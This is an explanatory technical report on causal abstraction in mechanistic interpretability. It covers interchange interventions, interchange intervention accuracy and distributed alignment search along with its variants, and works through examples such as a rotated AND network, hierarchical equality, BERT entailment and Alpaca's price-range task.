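# Learning high-level variables from data instead of specifying them by hand

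## What can be learned from data and what must still be specified

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computation. Their explanations are often small causal models, with a few variables that people can understand and a rule for how each one depends on the others. A researcher might propose, for example, that a language model decides whether a price lies within a range by checking whether it is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound. At first, researchers wrote such causal models entirely by hand and then searched the network for parts that behaved the same way. More recent methods can learn from data where in the network a variable is located, how much of the network it occupies, and, in the most ambitious cases, which variables there are.

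In one sense we already know every causal fact about a network, because we can read its weights and its activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) explains that we still lack a description that is faithful to the network and that people can understand. When a method claims to learn high-level variables, it therefore matters how much of the description came from the network and how much a person supplied.

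### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. For example, in the price task from *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) instructed Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model, to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts. The inputs are the price, the lower bound and the upper bound. One possible causal model adds two true-or-false variables, A ("the price is above the lower bound") and B ("the price is below the upper bound"), and answers yes when both are true.

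An intervention replaces the mechanism that normally sets a variable's value. If a researcher sets A to true, the model stops computing A from the price and computes everything that depends on A as though the price had cleared the lower bound. A simple classifier may be able to predict A from a network's activations, but, as Geiger and colleagues note, this does not guarantee that A plays any causal role in the network's behaviour. Researchers can test for a causal role directly by intervening on the activations and observing the network's answer.

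A neural network is a causal model under this definition. Its activations are the variables, and its weights determine the mechanisms. It is unusually easy to intervene on, because a researcher can set any activation exactly, which nobody can do with the variables of a brain or an economy. The network, with its thousands or millions of variables, is the low-level model. The small model is the high-level model, and its variables, A and B, are high-level variables.

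### When one model summarises another

Suppose someone overwrites a few activations in Alpaca. There are two ways to arrive at a high-level description of the result. One is to let the network run to the end and then summarise its state in terms of A, B and the answer. The other is to summarise first: work out which change to A or B the overwriting amounts to, and make that change in the high-level model. The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network when both routes lead to the same place, for every intervention under consideration. Write L for the low-level model, H for the high-level model, τ for the function that summarises low-level states and ω for the function that translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. The condition is then:

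τ(L after intervention i) = H after intervention ω(i)

This is the loosest version of the idea. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, whose work John Wentworth reviews in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, argued that this version is too general for most purposes because it lets anyone choose τ and ω separately. In their stricter version, the choice of τ determines which interventions correspond. An even stricter version, constructive abstraction, also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. Some low-level variables may belong to no group, and the summary leaves them out.

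Geiger and colleagues show that every summary of this constructive kind breaks down into three simple operations: dropping some variables, merging a group of variables into one, and merging values. For A in Alpaca, this would mean ignoring most activations, treating some of the rest as a unit, and sorting that unit's possible states into "true" and "false".

### Interchange interventions and how to score them

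When testing whether Alpaca contains A, it is easy to set A to true in the high-level model, but nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations would mean "true" in the network. The usual solution is to copy the pattern from another input on which A is true. The input being processed is called the base input, and the input that supplies the copied value is called the source input. An interchange intervention runs the network on the base input but replaces one internal value with the value it takes on the source input. This ensures that the copied value is one the network produces, rather than an arbitrary setting it would never reach by itself.

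Suppose the base input has a price of $1.00 and a range from $2.00 to $6.00, so A is false, B is true and the answer is no. The source input has a price of $9.00 and a range from $3.00 to $8.00, so A is true, B is false and the answer is again no. Copying A from the source into the base makes both variables true in the high-level model, which changes the answer to yes. This new answer is the counterfactual label. Neither input produces a yes by itself, so a network that outputs yes after the matching swap of activations shows a specific effect that the hypothesis predicted.

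Trained networks rarely match a high-level model perfectly, and researchers therefore report a proportion, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For n pairs of base input b and source input s,

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[network's answer after the swap on (b, s) = counterfactual label for (b, s)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. When an analysis swaps several variables at once, each can have its own source input, and the average runs over combinations of one base and several sources. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

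An IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline. Wu and colleagues found that randomly chosen directions in Alpaca's activations gave an IIA of about 0.50 for the model with A and B and about 0.60 for two rival models, because many swaps leave the right answer unchanged. The network's accuracy on the task also matters. Alpaca solved only 85% of the price problems, and on 1,000 problems that it got wrong, the best IIA for the model with A and B was 0.71, compared with 0.86 in the main experiment. IIA also compares only final answers, so it doesn't directly show the internal value that the swap moved.

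### Where to look inside the network

So far, this report has referred to "the matching swap of activations" without saying how to choose which activations to swap. Assigning each high-level variable its own neurons can fail because single neurons often help represent several concepts at once. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of this problem, a network that computes "p and q" for two inputs coded as 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so the first neuron equals about 0.94p − 0.34q and the second about 0.34p + 0.94q. The network answers true if the two add up to more than 1.8, and it is right on all four possible inputs.

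Let the base input be p = 0, q = 1 and the source input p = 1, q = 1. Copying the value of p from the source into the base should make the answer true. Copying the first neuron gives a sum of about 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network answers false. By this test, the network does not implement the obvious algorithm. But each variable is encoded along a direction that spans both neurons, and rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees gives coordinates that are exactly p and q. Copying the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives a sum of about 1.88, so the network answers true, as predicted.

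The rotation in this example is an alignment map, a term from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025). An alignment map is an invertible function that turns the activations of a layer (one stage of the network's processing) into the same number of new coordinates. Because the function is invertible, it loses no information. Each high-level variable gets its own set of the new coordinates, and the rest stay unused. The researcher maps the base and source activations into the new coordinates, copies the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and maps the result back so the network can continue.

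The map's freedom depends on an assumption about how networks store information, and Sutter and colleagues distinguish three. The identity map, which leaves the activations unchanged, fits the privileged bases hypothesis that individual neurons are the natural units. Some indirect evidence supports this hypothesis, such as unusually large activations that line up with particular neurons.

Using linear maps, usually rotations, reflects the linear representation hypothesis, which is the assumption that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of all possible activations, such as a line or a plane, and single neurons are a special case. Most work on causal abstraction in neural networks relies on this hypothesis, often without stating it.

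A non-linear map can be any invertible function, such as a neural network built to run backwards. Such maps suit the non-linear representation hypothesis, which holds that information may sit in curved or otherwise irregular regions. Researchers have already found some non-linear representations, including "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks. Geiger and colleagues would prefer a theory of abstraction that builds in none of these assumptions and leaves the matter to experiment. Complete freedom is a problem, however, because an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues prove under fairly mild conditions.

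### Who makes which choice

Any analysis of this kind has to settle five things:

1. which high-level variables exist, and what values they take;
2. how these variables cause one another;
3. where the network encodes each of them;
4. how large each encoding is, meaning how many coordinates it occupies;
5. how flexible the alignment map may be.

The first item is easy to underrate, particularly the part about values. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that a target's being crimson causes the pecking would be misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet target. A variable with a value for each shade of red is too fine for describing what causes the pecking, even though it records the shades correctly.

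The second item matters because good performance on a task does not show how the network does it. Wu and colleagues wrote four causal models for the price task. The first contains only A, and the second contains A and B. The third finds the midpoint of the range and measures how far the price is from it. The fourth keeps the whole range as a single variable and compares the price with it at the last step. All four give the right answer to every price problem, so Alpaca's correct answers are not evidence for any one of them over the others.

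The methods differ in how many of the five choices they automate. The oldest is a brute-force search that tries candidate groups of neurons and keeps the group with the highest IIA. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns a rotation of the activations. Boundless DAS, from Wu and colleagues, also learns the size of each encoding. In HyperDAS (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a second neural network takes a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", as input and selects the tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) and the subspace to intervene on.

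Unlabelled methods start without a proposed high-level model. Two examples are principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Joint methods, such as causal feature learning, aim to learn the variables and their causal graph together from data.

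| Method | Variables and their values | How they cause one another | Where the network encodes them | Size of each encoding | Flexibility of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search over neurons | Person | Person | Search, among groups that a person lists | Person, through the list of groups | Person: identity |
| DAS | Person | Person | Learned directions; person picks the layer and token position | Person | Person: linear |
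| Boundless DAS | Person | Person | Learned directions; person picks the layers and tokens to try | Learned | Person: linear |
| HyperDAS | Person | Person | Learned token positions and directions; person picks the layer | Person | Person: linear |
| Unlabelled subspace methods | Learned candidates; a person interprets them afterwards | Not covered | Learned directions; person picks the layer | Settled later, when someone matches features to variables | Person: linear for principal components, a one-layer encoder and decoder for a typical SAE |
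| Joint learning of variables and graph | Learned | Learned | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Person, by choosing what kind of function to fit |

A later method in the DAS family may require users to specify something that an earlier one learns. HyperDAS learns which token positions to use, but users must again choose the size of the encoding. Sun and colleagues tried subspaces with between 32 and 2,048 dimensions, out of 4,096, and settled on 128. Boundless DAS learns the size, although in the price experiments Wu and colleagues required all variables in a model to have encodings of equal size, and they chose seven of Alpaca's 32 layers to examine. In every row of the table, a person must specify what is in the last column, because any learning method needs some limit on the functions it may consider.

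Unlabelled methods only partly avoid the need to specify high-level variables by hand. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelling them, so someone still has to work out which high-level variable, if any, each direction corresponds to. Geiger and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One trains a simple classifier to pick the features that best predict the variable, and the other learns which features to swap so that interventions have the intended effect. Both require someone to define the variable first. Sparse autoencoders also never reconstruct the activations perfectly, so they are only approximately invertible and do not quite qualify as alignment maps.

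### What DAS does not learn

DAS learns where a network encodes a variable, but a person must specify what the variable means. They do this through the counterfactual labels, which are the only part of the procedure that refers to prices or bounds. DAS then adjusts the rotation until swaps in the network produce those labels.

In the earlier pair of price problems, if the high-level model contains A and B, copying A from the source gives the label yes. If the researcher instead believes that the network carries the whole range forward as one variable, copying that variable gives the base input a range from 3.00 to 8.00. The price of 1.00 lies outside that range, so the label is no. DAS would therefore train towards opposite answers on this pair and look for a different subspace, even though the network and the two inputs are the same. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own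 method, writing that "we are limited by the space of causal models we think to test ourselves". They add that even a perfect IIA identifies one correct causal structure, and perhaps not the only one.

HyperDAS takes a written description of the target concept, such as "birth year", but its supervision still comes from labels. In the dataset that Sun and colleagues used, one base text asks for Albert Einstein's field of study, and the source text mentions Marie Curie. The label is chemistry if the target concept is field of study, but it stays physics if the target is birth year, because changing Einstein's birth year should not affect his field. Someone had to know which attributes are separate from each other before creating the training data.

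A person can also supply the wrong meaning for a variable and still get a perfect score. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. They then used DAS to look for a variable that records whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car", and found a subspace with an IIA of 100%. But they could also split that subspace into one part for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace therefore stored the two words, from which later layers could work out the entailment. They ran a similar test on a smaller network trained to compare pairs of objects, using a variable for "the first two objects are equal". When they looked for the identity of the first object inside that subspace, IIA was only about 50%, which is chance, so this network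 did seem to encode equality itself.

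## Finding where a named variable is encoded

Once a person has written a high-level model and worked out its counterfactual labels, DAS can look for the part of the network that plays each variable's role. Geiger and colleagues designed it to replace brute-force search over groups of neurons, which soon becomes impractical. They estimated that trying every group of 16 neurons in a layer of 32 would take about 600 million seconds (19 years), while DAS took 502 seconds on the same task.

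### From a high-level model to a trained rotation

The simplest experiment uses a task called hierarchical equality, which psychologists use to test reasoning about relations. The input is a row of four objects. The answer is true if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and otherwise it is false. An obvious high-level model has two true-or-false variables, E₁ ("the first two objects are equal") and E₂ ("the last two objects are equal"), and answers true when E₁ and E₂ have the same value.

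The researcher then draws base and source inputs and computes the counterfactual label for each combination. Geiger's code tutorial, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, uses the base input BBCD and the source input ABCC, where each letter is an object. In the base, E₁ is true and E₂ is false. In the source, E₁ is false. Copying E₁ from the source makes both variables false in the high-level model, so the counterfactual label is true, although the correct label for each input alone is false. A program can generate as many of these labels as needed, and Geiger and colleagues used 640,000 examples to train each rotation for this task.

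On the network's side, the researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable will get. Sutter and colleagues call this number the intervention size, and it stays fixed while DAS runs (the next section covers methods that learn it). Let h(b) be the layer's n activations on the base input and h(s) its activations on a source input. DAS learns an n × n orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the activations without stretching them. The inverse of such a matrix is its transpose, Rᵀ, so undoing the rotation is easy. With k source inputs, one for each variable that the researcher wants to swap, the new activations are

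h* = Rᵀ ( P₀ R h(b) + P₁ R h(s₁) + … + P_k R h(s_k) )

Here P₁ keeps the coordinates that belong to the first swapped variable and sets all others to zero, and so on up to P_k. P₀ keeps every coordinate that no source overwrites. If the researcher swaps only E₁, the coordinates for E₂ therefore keep their base values. So do the leftover coordinates that belong to no variable, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats as a separate subspace for activity that is irrelevant to the behaviour under study. With a single source, the formula reduces to

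h* = h(b) + Rᵀ P₁ R ( h(s) − h(b) )

The swap takes the difference between the two inputs' activations, keeps only the part in the chosen subspace, and adds it to the base input's activation.

The network then continues from h* and assigns a probability to each possible answer. DAS scores the result by cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives high probability to the counterfactual label y*:

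Loss(R) = − Σ log p( y* | b, h* )

The sum runs over the sampled combinations of base and sources. At the start, R is roughly random, so the swap moves an arbitrary mixture of information. Gradient descent computes how a small change to R would affect the loss, adjusts R to reduce the loss, and repeats this over many batches.

DAS updates only the rotation and keeps both the network's weights and the high-level model frozen. Interchange intervention training, an earlier method, uses the same kind of loss to change a network's weights until the network behaves like a chosen high-level model. If DAS also changed the weights, a high score might reflect structure that the analysis had put into the network.

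A full rotation matrix for 512 activations has about 260,000 entries. For all the token positions in one layer of BERT, Geiger and colleagues put the number at about 15.4 billion, so they examined a single position. They also noted that a swap depends only on the directions assigned to a variable, so a two-dimensional variable among 512 activations needs only about 512 × 2 numbers. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) takes advantage of this by giving each true-or-false variable a single direction, and it trains a separate DAS intervention for every candidate layer and token position.

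### The Boolean AND network by hand

The previous section's network for computing "p and q" is small enough to check completely. Its output is O = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8, where H₁ and H₂ are the values of its two hidden neurons. An output above zero means true.

| Input [p, q] | H₁ | H₂ | O | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.800 | false |
| [0, 1] | −0.342 | 0.940 | −1.202 | false |
| [1, 0] | 0.940 | 0.342 | −0.518 | false |
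| [1, 1] | 0.598 | 1.282 | 0.079 | true |

In the previous section's example, the base is [0, 1], the source is [1, 1], and copying p should make the answer true. Swapping the neuron H₁ gives O = −0.263, so the network answers false. Setting H₁ to 1.34 by hand would raise O to 0.48 and flip the answer, but the network doesn't produce that value on any of its four inputs. Swapping the first rotated coordinate instead gives O = +0.079 and the answer true, because it exactly recreates the network's activations on [1, 1].

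The failure of the neuron swap is easy to miss because copying H₁ gives the right answer on 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source, an IIA of 94%. The swap even works on the same two inputs in the opposite direction. With [1, 1] as the base and [0, 1] as the source, the output is −0.342 + 1.282 − 1.8 = −0.86, which is correctly false. *Bucketing the Good Apples* counts two inputs as interchangeable only if swaps succeed both ways, which catches asymmetries like this.

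In this example, Geiger and colleagues knew the right angle because they had built the network. DAS would have to find it from the loss, and no single pair is enough. On the pair with base [0, 1] and source [1, 1], O keeps rising past 20 degrees and peaks at 0.146 at 32.5 degrees, so training on this pair alone would overshoot. At 32.5 degrees, copying the supposed value of p from [1, 0] into [1, 1] should change nothing, since p is 1 in both, but it lowers O to −0.22 and makes the answer false. The full set of 16 combinations rules this angle out, but every rotation between about 14 and 23 degrees gets all 16 right, so a perfect IIA only narrows the direction to a range.

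### Choosing pairs that separate the hypotheses

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate. A toy version of hierarchical equality with three possible objects has 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs, so a computer can test every pair. For most networks, researchers have to sample pairs, and how they sample affects what the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) means.

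Purely random sampling can make the test too easy. Geiger's tutorial uses a pool of 20 objects. If all four objects were drawn from it independently, the first two would match only 5% of the time. E₁ would then have the same value in base and source about 90% of the time, so a swap that did nothing would score an IIA of about 90%. The tutorial avoids this by deciding which pairs match before choosing the objects, so that matching and non-matching pairs are equally common.

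The base and source inputs also need to distinguish the proposed high-level model from its rivals. Suppose the network doesn't compute E₁ early on, and instead carries the first object forward unchanged until the final comparison. The base BBCD and source ABCC can't reveal this, because both hypotheses predict that the output will be true. Copying E₁ from the source sets the first pair to unequal, and so does copying the object A, since the base becomes ABCD.

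A base of ABCD and a source of EEFG would distinguish the two hypotheses. Copying E₁ makes only the first pair equal, so the label is false. Copying the object E gives EBCD, where neither pair is equal, so the label is true. If every input uses new objects, the hypotheses predict different labels whenever the source's first two objects match, and only then, so a researcher who used only sources with unequal first pairs could not tell them apart.

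Language models raise the same problem in less obvious ways. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model answers multiple-choice questions by working out the position of the right choice and then looking up its letter. Suppose the right answer is the fourth choice, D, in the base and the second choice, B, in the source. Copying either the position or the letter gives B. They therefore randomised the choice letters as well. If the source labels its second choice Q, copying the position still gives B, because that is the base's second letter, while copying the letter gives Q. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive ways of sampling can leave out such cases entirely.

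They also include swaps that should have no effect. In their task about cities, the variables are a city's country, continent and language. Half of the base prompts ask about the variable the swap targets, and the other half ask about a different one. If the swap targets the continent, a question about the language should get the same answer as before. Checking this catches swaps that overwrite everything the model has stored about the city. For continents in Gemma 2, a small open language model, copying the entire activation vector got an average IIA of 48% across layers, compared with 75% for DAS.

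Mueller and colleagues drop every example where the language model answers the base or the source incorrectly. The high-level model always answers correctly, so if the language model gets the base wrong, the two disagree even before the swap. If the language model gets the source wrong, it may have computed the wrong value for the variable, in which case the copied activations don't encode the value the label assumes. Without this filter, a low IIA could mean either that the researcher looked in the wrong place or that the language model is bad at the task.

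After this filtering, the result applies only to examples the network gets right. Gemma 2 answered 79% of the benchmark's easier science questions correctly, so the filter removes at least a fifth of them. The high-level model may describe those failures poorly, as the lower IIA on Alpaca's wrong answers in the price task suggested. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension. Geiger and colleagues did not need to filter in their two original experiments because they first trained each network until it got every training and test example right.

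### Hierarchical equality

For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues trained a feed-forward network with three hidden layers on 1.92 million examples. Each object was a random list of four numbers, and the test used objects that were not in the training data. They then ran DAS with three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. One had both E₁ and E₂, another had only E₁, and the third had a variable for the identity of the first object and made all comparisons in the final step.

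They also tested how much the rotation mattered by comparing DAS with two ways of assigning variables to whole neurons. One was a brute-force search over windows of adjacent neurons. The other replaced the rotation DAS had learned with the closest assignment of single neurons.

With 16 neurons in the first hidden layer and eight coordinates per variable, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the model with E₁ and E₂. The brute-force search reached 0.60. It tried only adjacent neurons, so it missed better assignments, such as the one closest to the DAS rotation, which reached 0.73. The gap between rotated directions and neurons may therefore be smaller than the difference between 1.00 and 0.60, although nobody could check every assignment.

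The choice of layer mattered as much as the rotation. With the same 16 neurons and eight coordinates, IIA fell to 0.57 in the second hidden layer and 0.50 in the third. A natural explanation is that the network has begun to combine the two comparisons by then, so these layers no longer hold them separately. Running DAS on a single layer cannot reveal this, and a researcher who had examined only the third would have wrongly rejected a high-level model that fits the first layer perfectly.

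Even in the right layer, a score may be low because the search missed the best rotation. With eight coordinates in a layer of 16 neurons, the model with only E₁ scored 0.90. A better rotation almost certainly existed, because the one that scored 1.00 for E₁ and E₂ together contains eight coordinates that work for E₁. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the starting point of the optimisation matters. They trained each rotation from three random starting points and reported the best result.

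The IIAs they report are also for the pairs they trained the rotation on, although they tracked accuracy on unseen pairs too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* instead defines IIA on new intervention data, which guards against a rotation that only fits the training pairs.

Geiger and colleagues also checked whether DAS could produce a high IIA when a network had learned nothing. They ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which solved hierarchical equality only at chance. The IIA did not rise above chance in small networks, but it began to rise as they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as evidence that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. That seems fair for networks of the size they had trained, but the rise in IIA shows that even a linear search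 can find some accidental structure in a large enough layer.

### Lexical entailment

The entailment experiment applied DAS to BERT, which has 12 layers. The two sentences in each example differ by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". About half of the examples contain a negation, which reverses the relationship. "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail "The people are not playing instruments", since they might be playing drums.

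The proposed high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first of the differing words entails the second. The model answers with the relation between the words, reversing it if there is a negation. The taxi example can serve as the base and the sitar example as the source. Copying the negation variable into the taxi example changes the answer from "entails" to "neutral". Copying the word-entailment variable does not change the answer, because "sitars" entails "instruments" just as "taxi" entails "car". This pair therefore tests whether DAS has separated the two variables.

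Geiger and colleagues searched layers 7, 9 and 11 at the position of a marker token that BERT uses to classify the whole input. Layer 9 matched the high-level model best. The IIA there was 0.96 with 64 coordinates for each variable, 0.99 with 128, and 1.00 with 256. In layer 7 it stayed between 0.65 and 0.67.

The table gives the highest IIA over the sizes they tried, in the best layer for each task.

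| Task and layer | Variables in the high-level model | DAS | Closest neuron assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, first hidden layer | Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Hierarchical equality, first hidden layer | Equality of the first two objects | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Hierarchical equality, first hidden layer | Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Entailment, layer 9 | Negation and word entailment | 1.00 | 0.51 |
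| Entailment, layer 9 | Word entailment | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Entailment, layer 9 | Identity of one word | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The rows about identity suggest a difference between the two networks. In hierarchical equality, the rival model scored near chance, which is evidence against it. But in the entailment task the rival scored 0.96, so DAS could manipulate the identity of a single word almost as reliably as the relation between two words.

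### Why a perfect IIA missed the two words

Geiger and colleagues then searched inside the subspace they had found for word entailment. They froze the learned rotation and trained a second one that acted only on the entailment coordinates, using half of them to encode a word's identity. As the previous section reported, these smaller swaps also worked, which showed that the subspace stored both words.

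The original test could not have shown this, because it always copied the whole subspace. Suppose the base words are "bird" and "animal" and the source words are "mallard" and "duck", with no negation. The first word entails the second in both cases. If the subspace stores a single value for "entails", copying it moves the value "true". If it stores the two words, copying it moves both "mallard" and "duck", and later layers compare them and also compute "true". The final answer is the same under both possibilities for every base and source, because copying both words preserves the relation between them, so testing more pairs would not have helped.

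Copying half of the subspace moves one word without the other. If only "duck" moves from the source to the base, the words become "bird" and "duck". Being a bird doesn't entail being a duck, so the answer should change to "neutral". A single stored value could not produce this change, because it is "true" in both inputs. Geiger and colleagues chose replacement words that were more general or more specific than the word they would be compared with, because words such as "car" and "tree" have no clear entailment relation and the high-level model would have no reliable label for them.

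Geiger and colleagues describe the hierarchical equality network as truly implementing a symbolic algorithm because the same follow-up failed on it. This claim goes further than the evidence, because a failed search rules out only the encodings it could have found. Their search used rotations, so it could have missed a non-linear encoding of the objects. A later section returns to this task with non-linear maps.

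A researcher also has to think of the right follow-up. Sutter and colleagues observe that analysts usually treat a low-loss alignment map as sufficient evidence that the network implements the algorithm. In the entailment case, the loss was low and the network behaved as the high-level model predicted under every swap in the test, but it was a mistake to infer that the network had already computed the relation by layer 9.

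### Results on larger language models

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with other methods on several language models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. On easier science questions, DAS had an average IIA across layers of 76% in Gemma and 74% in Llama for the position of the right choice. Learning which individual neurons to swap gave 63% and 69%, and copying the full activation vector gave 43% and 47%.

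They conclude that DAS consistently performs best, which is nearly always true for averages across layers. For the best single layer, however, copying the full vector can do better. It reached 100% in both models for the letter of the right answer, compared with 94% and 99% for DAS. This is not surprising, since a layer can be copied as a whole when all that remains is to output the letter. DAS has a greater advantage where a layer holds several variables that must change independently. For the position of the right choice, its best layer reached 88% in Gemma, compared with 74% for the full vector.

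The benchmark also includes two-digit addition, where a plausible high-level variable is whether to carry a one from the units to the tens. With a base of 17 + 25 and a source of 30 + 47, copying the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32, because the source has nothing to carry. DAS reached only 35% in the best layer of Gemma, which Mueller and colleagues consider chance, and 65% in Llama. They suggest that the models may have no such variable or may encode it non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition built on the same benchmark, methods with non-linear components located variables substantially better.

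## Learning the size and position of the encoding

In every DAS result so far, someone chose three settings before training: the number of coordinates to swap, the layer, and the token position. Gradient descent can't learn these settings directly because it relies on how the loss responds to very small changes, and these settings change in whole steps, such as from 64 coordinates to 65 or from layer 9 to layer 10. Researchers therefore train a separate rotation for each combination they want to try and keep the best one.

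### What a search by hand costs

Wu and colleagues point out that trying every size in a layer with 1,024 activations would require running DAS 1,024 times. Alpaca has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, and one training run in their study took about an hour and a half. At that speed, testing all the sizes one after another for a single token and layer would take more than eight months.

Researchers still commonly try a few sizes without knowing whether the right one is among them. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which looks for the variables that models use to add and subtract, compares 16, 22 and 32 coordinates. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a sweep on a small Qwen model in which the answer changed as intended in 88% of cases with one direction, 97% with two, and 100% with 4, 8 or 16. A perfect score therefore wasn't enough to determine how many directions the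 variable needed.

The swap moves only part of the variable if the subspace is too small, and it may overwrite other information that the network uses if the subspace is too large. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct, the DAS effect peaked between one and five dimensions, and it was weaker at 32 dimensions in four of the five models.

### How Boundless DAS learns a size

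Boundless DAS replaces the fixed number of coordinates with boundaries that can move during training. Suppose the rotated activations have d coordinates, numbered in order. Variable j gets the coordinates between a boundary b_j and the next boundary b_(j+1), and both boundaries can take any value between 0 and d, including fractions. The mask M_j then determines how much of each coordinate the swap copies from the source:

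M_j(k) = sigmoid((k − b_j) / β) × sigmoid((b_(j+1) − k) / β)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 for large negative numbers, 0.5 at zero and close to 1 for large positive numbers. The first factor is therefore close to 1 for coordinates well above the lower boundary, and the second is close to 1 for coordinates well below the upper boundary. The temperature β controls how gradually the mask falls off at its edges.

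Take eight coordinates and one variable, with boundaries at 0 and 3.5. At a temperature of 1, the mask value for coordinate 4 is sigmoid(4) × sigmoid(−0.5) = 0.982 × 0.378 = 0.371. At a temperature of 0.1, it is sigmoid(40) × sigmoid(−5), or about 0.007. The full masks are:

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.593 | 0.371 | 0.181 | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
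| Temperature 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Binary mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a single source input, the new activations are

h* = h(b) + Rᵀ ( M ∘ R ( h(s) − h(b) ) )

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. This is the DAS swap with the soft mask in place of the projection. If coordinate 4 is 2 in the base and 10 in the source, the swap sets it to about 5 at a temperature of 1, and to about 2.05 at a temperature of 0.1.

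The soft mask makes the size of the encoding trainable. If the upper boundary moves from 3.5 to 3.6 at a temperature of 1, the mask value for coordinate 4 rises from 0.371 to 0.394, which slightly changes the network's answer and the loss. Gradient descent can therefore move the boundary in the direction that reduces the loss. It adjusts the rotation at the same time, using the same cross-entropy loss as DAS. The mask always selects consecutive coordinates, but this doesn't limit which directions it can select, because the rotation can put any direction in any position.

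Wu and colleagues lower the temperature from 50 to 0.10 during training. At a temperature of 50, a mask falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over about 220 of the 4,096 coordinates, so the loss responds to many coordinates on both sides of the boundary. By the end, only the coordinates right beside the boundary have intermediate values. For evaluation, they round every mask value to 0 or 1, because a partly copied coordinate mixes two activations and the original question was about swapping whole ones.

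The loss they describe has no term that favors a small subspace, so a subspace smaller than the learned one might also work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds a penalty on size and reports much smaller subspaces for a variable that records which frequency band an input belongs to. The subspace took up about 29 of 512 dimensions in the smallest Pythia language model tested and about 12 of 2,048 in the largest, with an IIA of 1.0 throughout.

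*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) uses a variant of DAS that learns which variable each rotated coordinate belongs to, so it needs no boundaries between consecutive blocks.

### The Alpaca experiment

Wu and colleagues tested Boundless DAS in 2023 on Alpaca, a version of the LLaMA language model trained to follow instructions. They needed a task with an intermediate step that the model could solve reliably, but the open models they tried, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, mostly failed at mathematics, logic and code. They settled on the price task. The amounts ran from 0.00 to 9.99, and the two bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many errors outside those limits.

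They trained on 20,000 pairs for each high-level model and tested on 1,000 new ones. Boundless DAS learned the size of the subspace but not its location, so they ran it separately at seven layers and every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They ran each experiment from three random starting points and reported the best result. The table gives the highest IIA at any location and the approximate IIA for random directions.

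| High-level model | Best IIA | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| A only: the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A and B: the price is above the lower bound and below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Distance of the price from the midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The whole range as one variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca's own accuracy on the task was 0.85. An IIA of 0.90 can exceed this because a swap sometimes puts the network in a better state than the one it reached by itself. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against each bound separately, and they rejected the models based on the midpoint and the whole range. The comparison with random directions supports their conclusion more strongly than the raw scores do, because the accepted models beat that baseline by about 0.4 and the rejected ones by only about 0.1.

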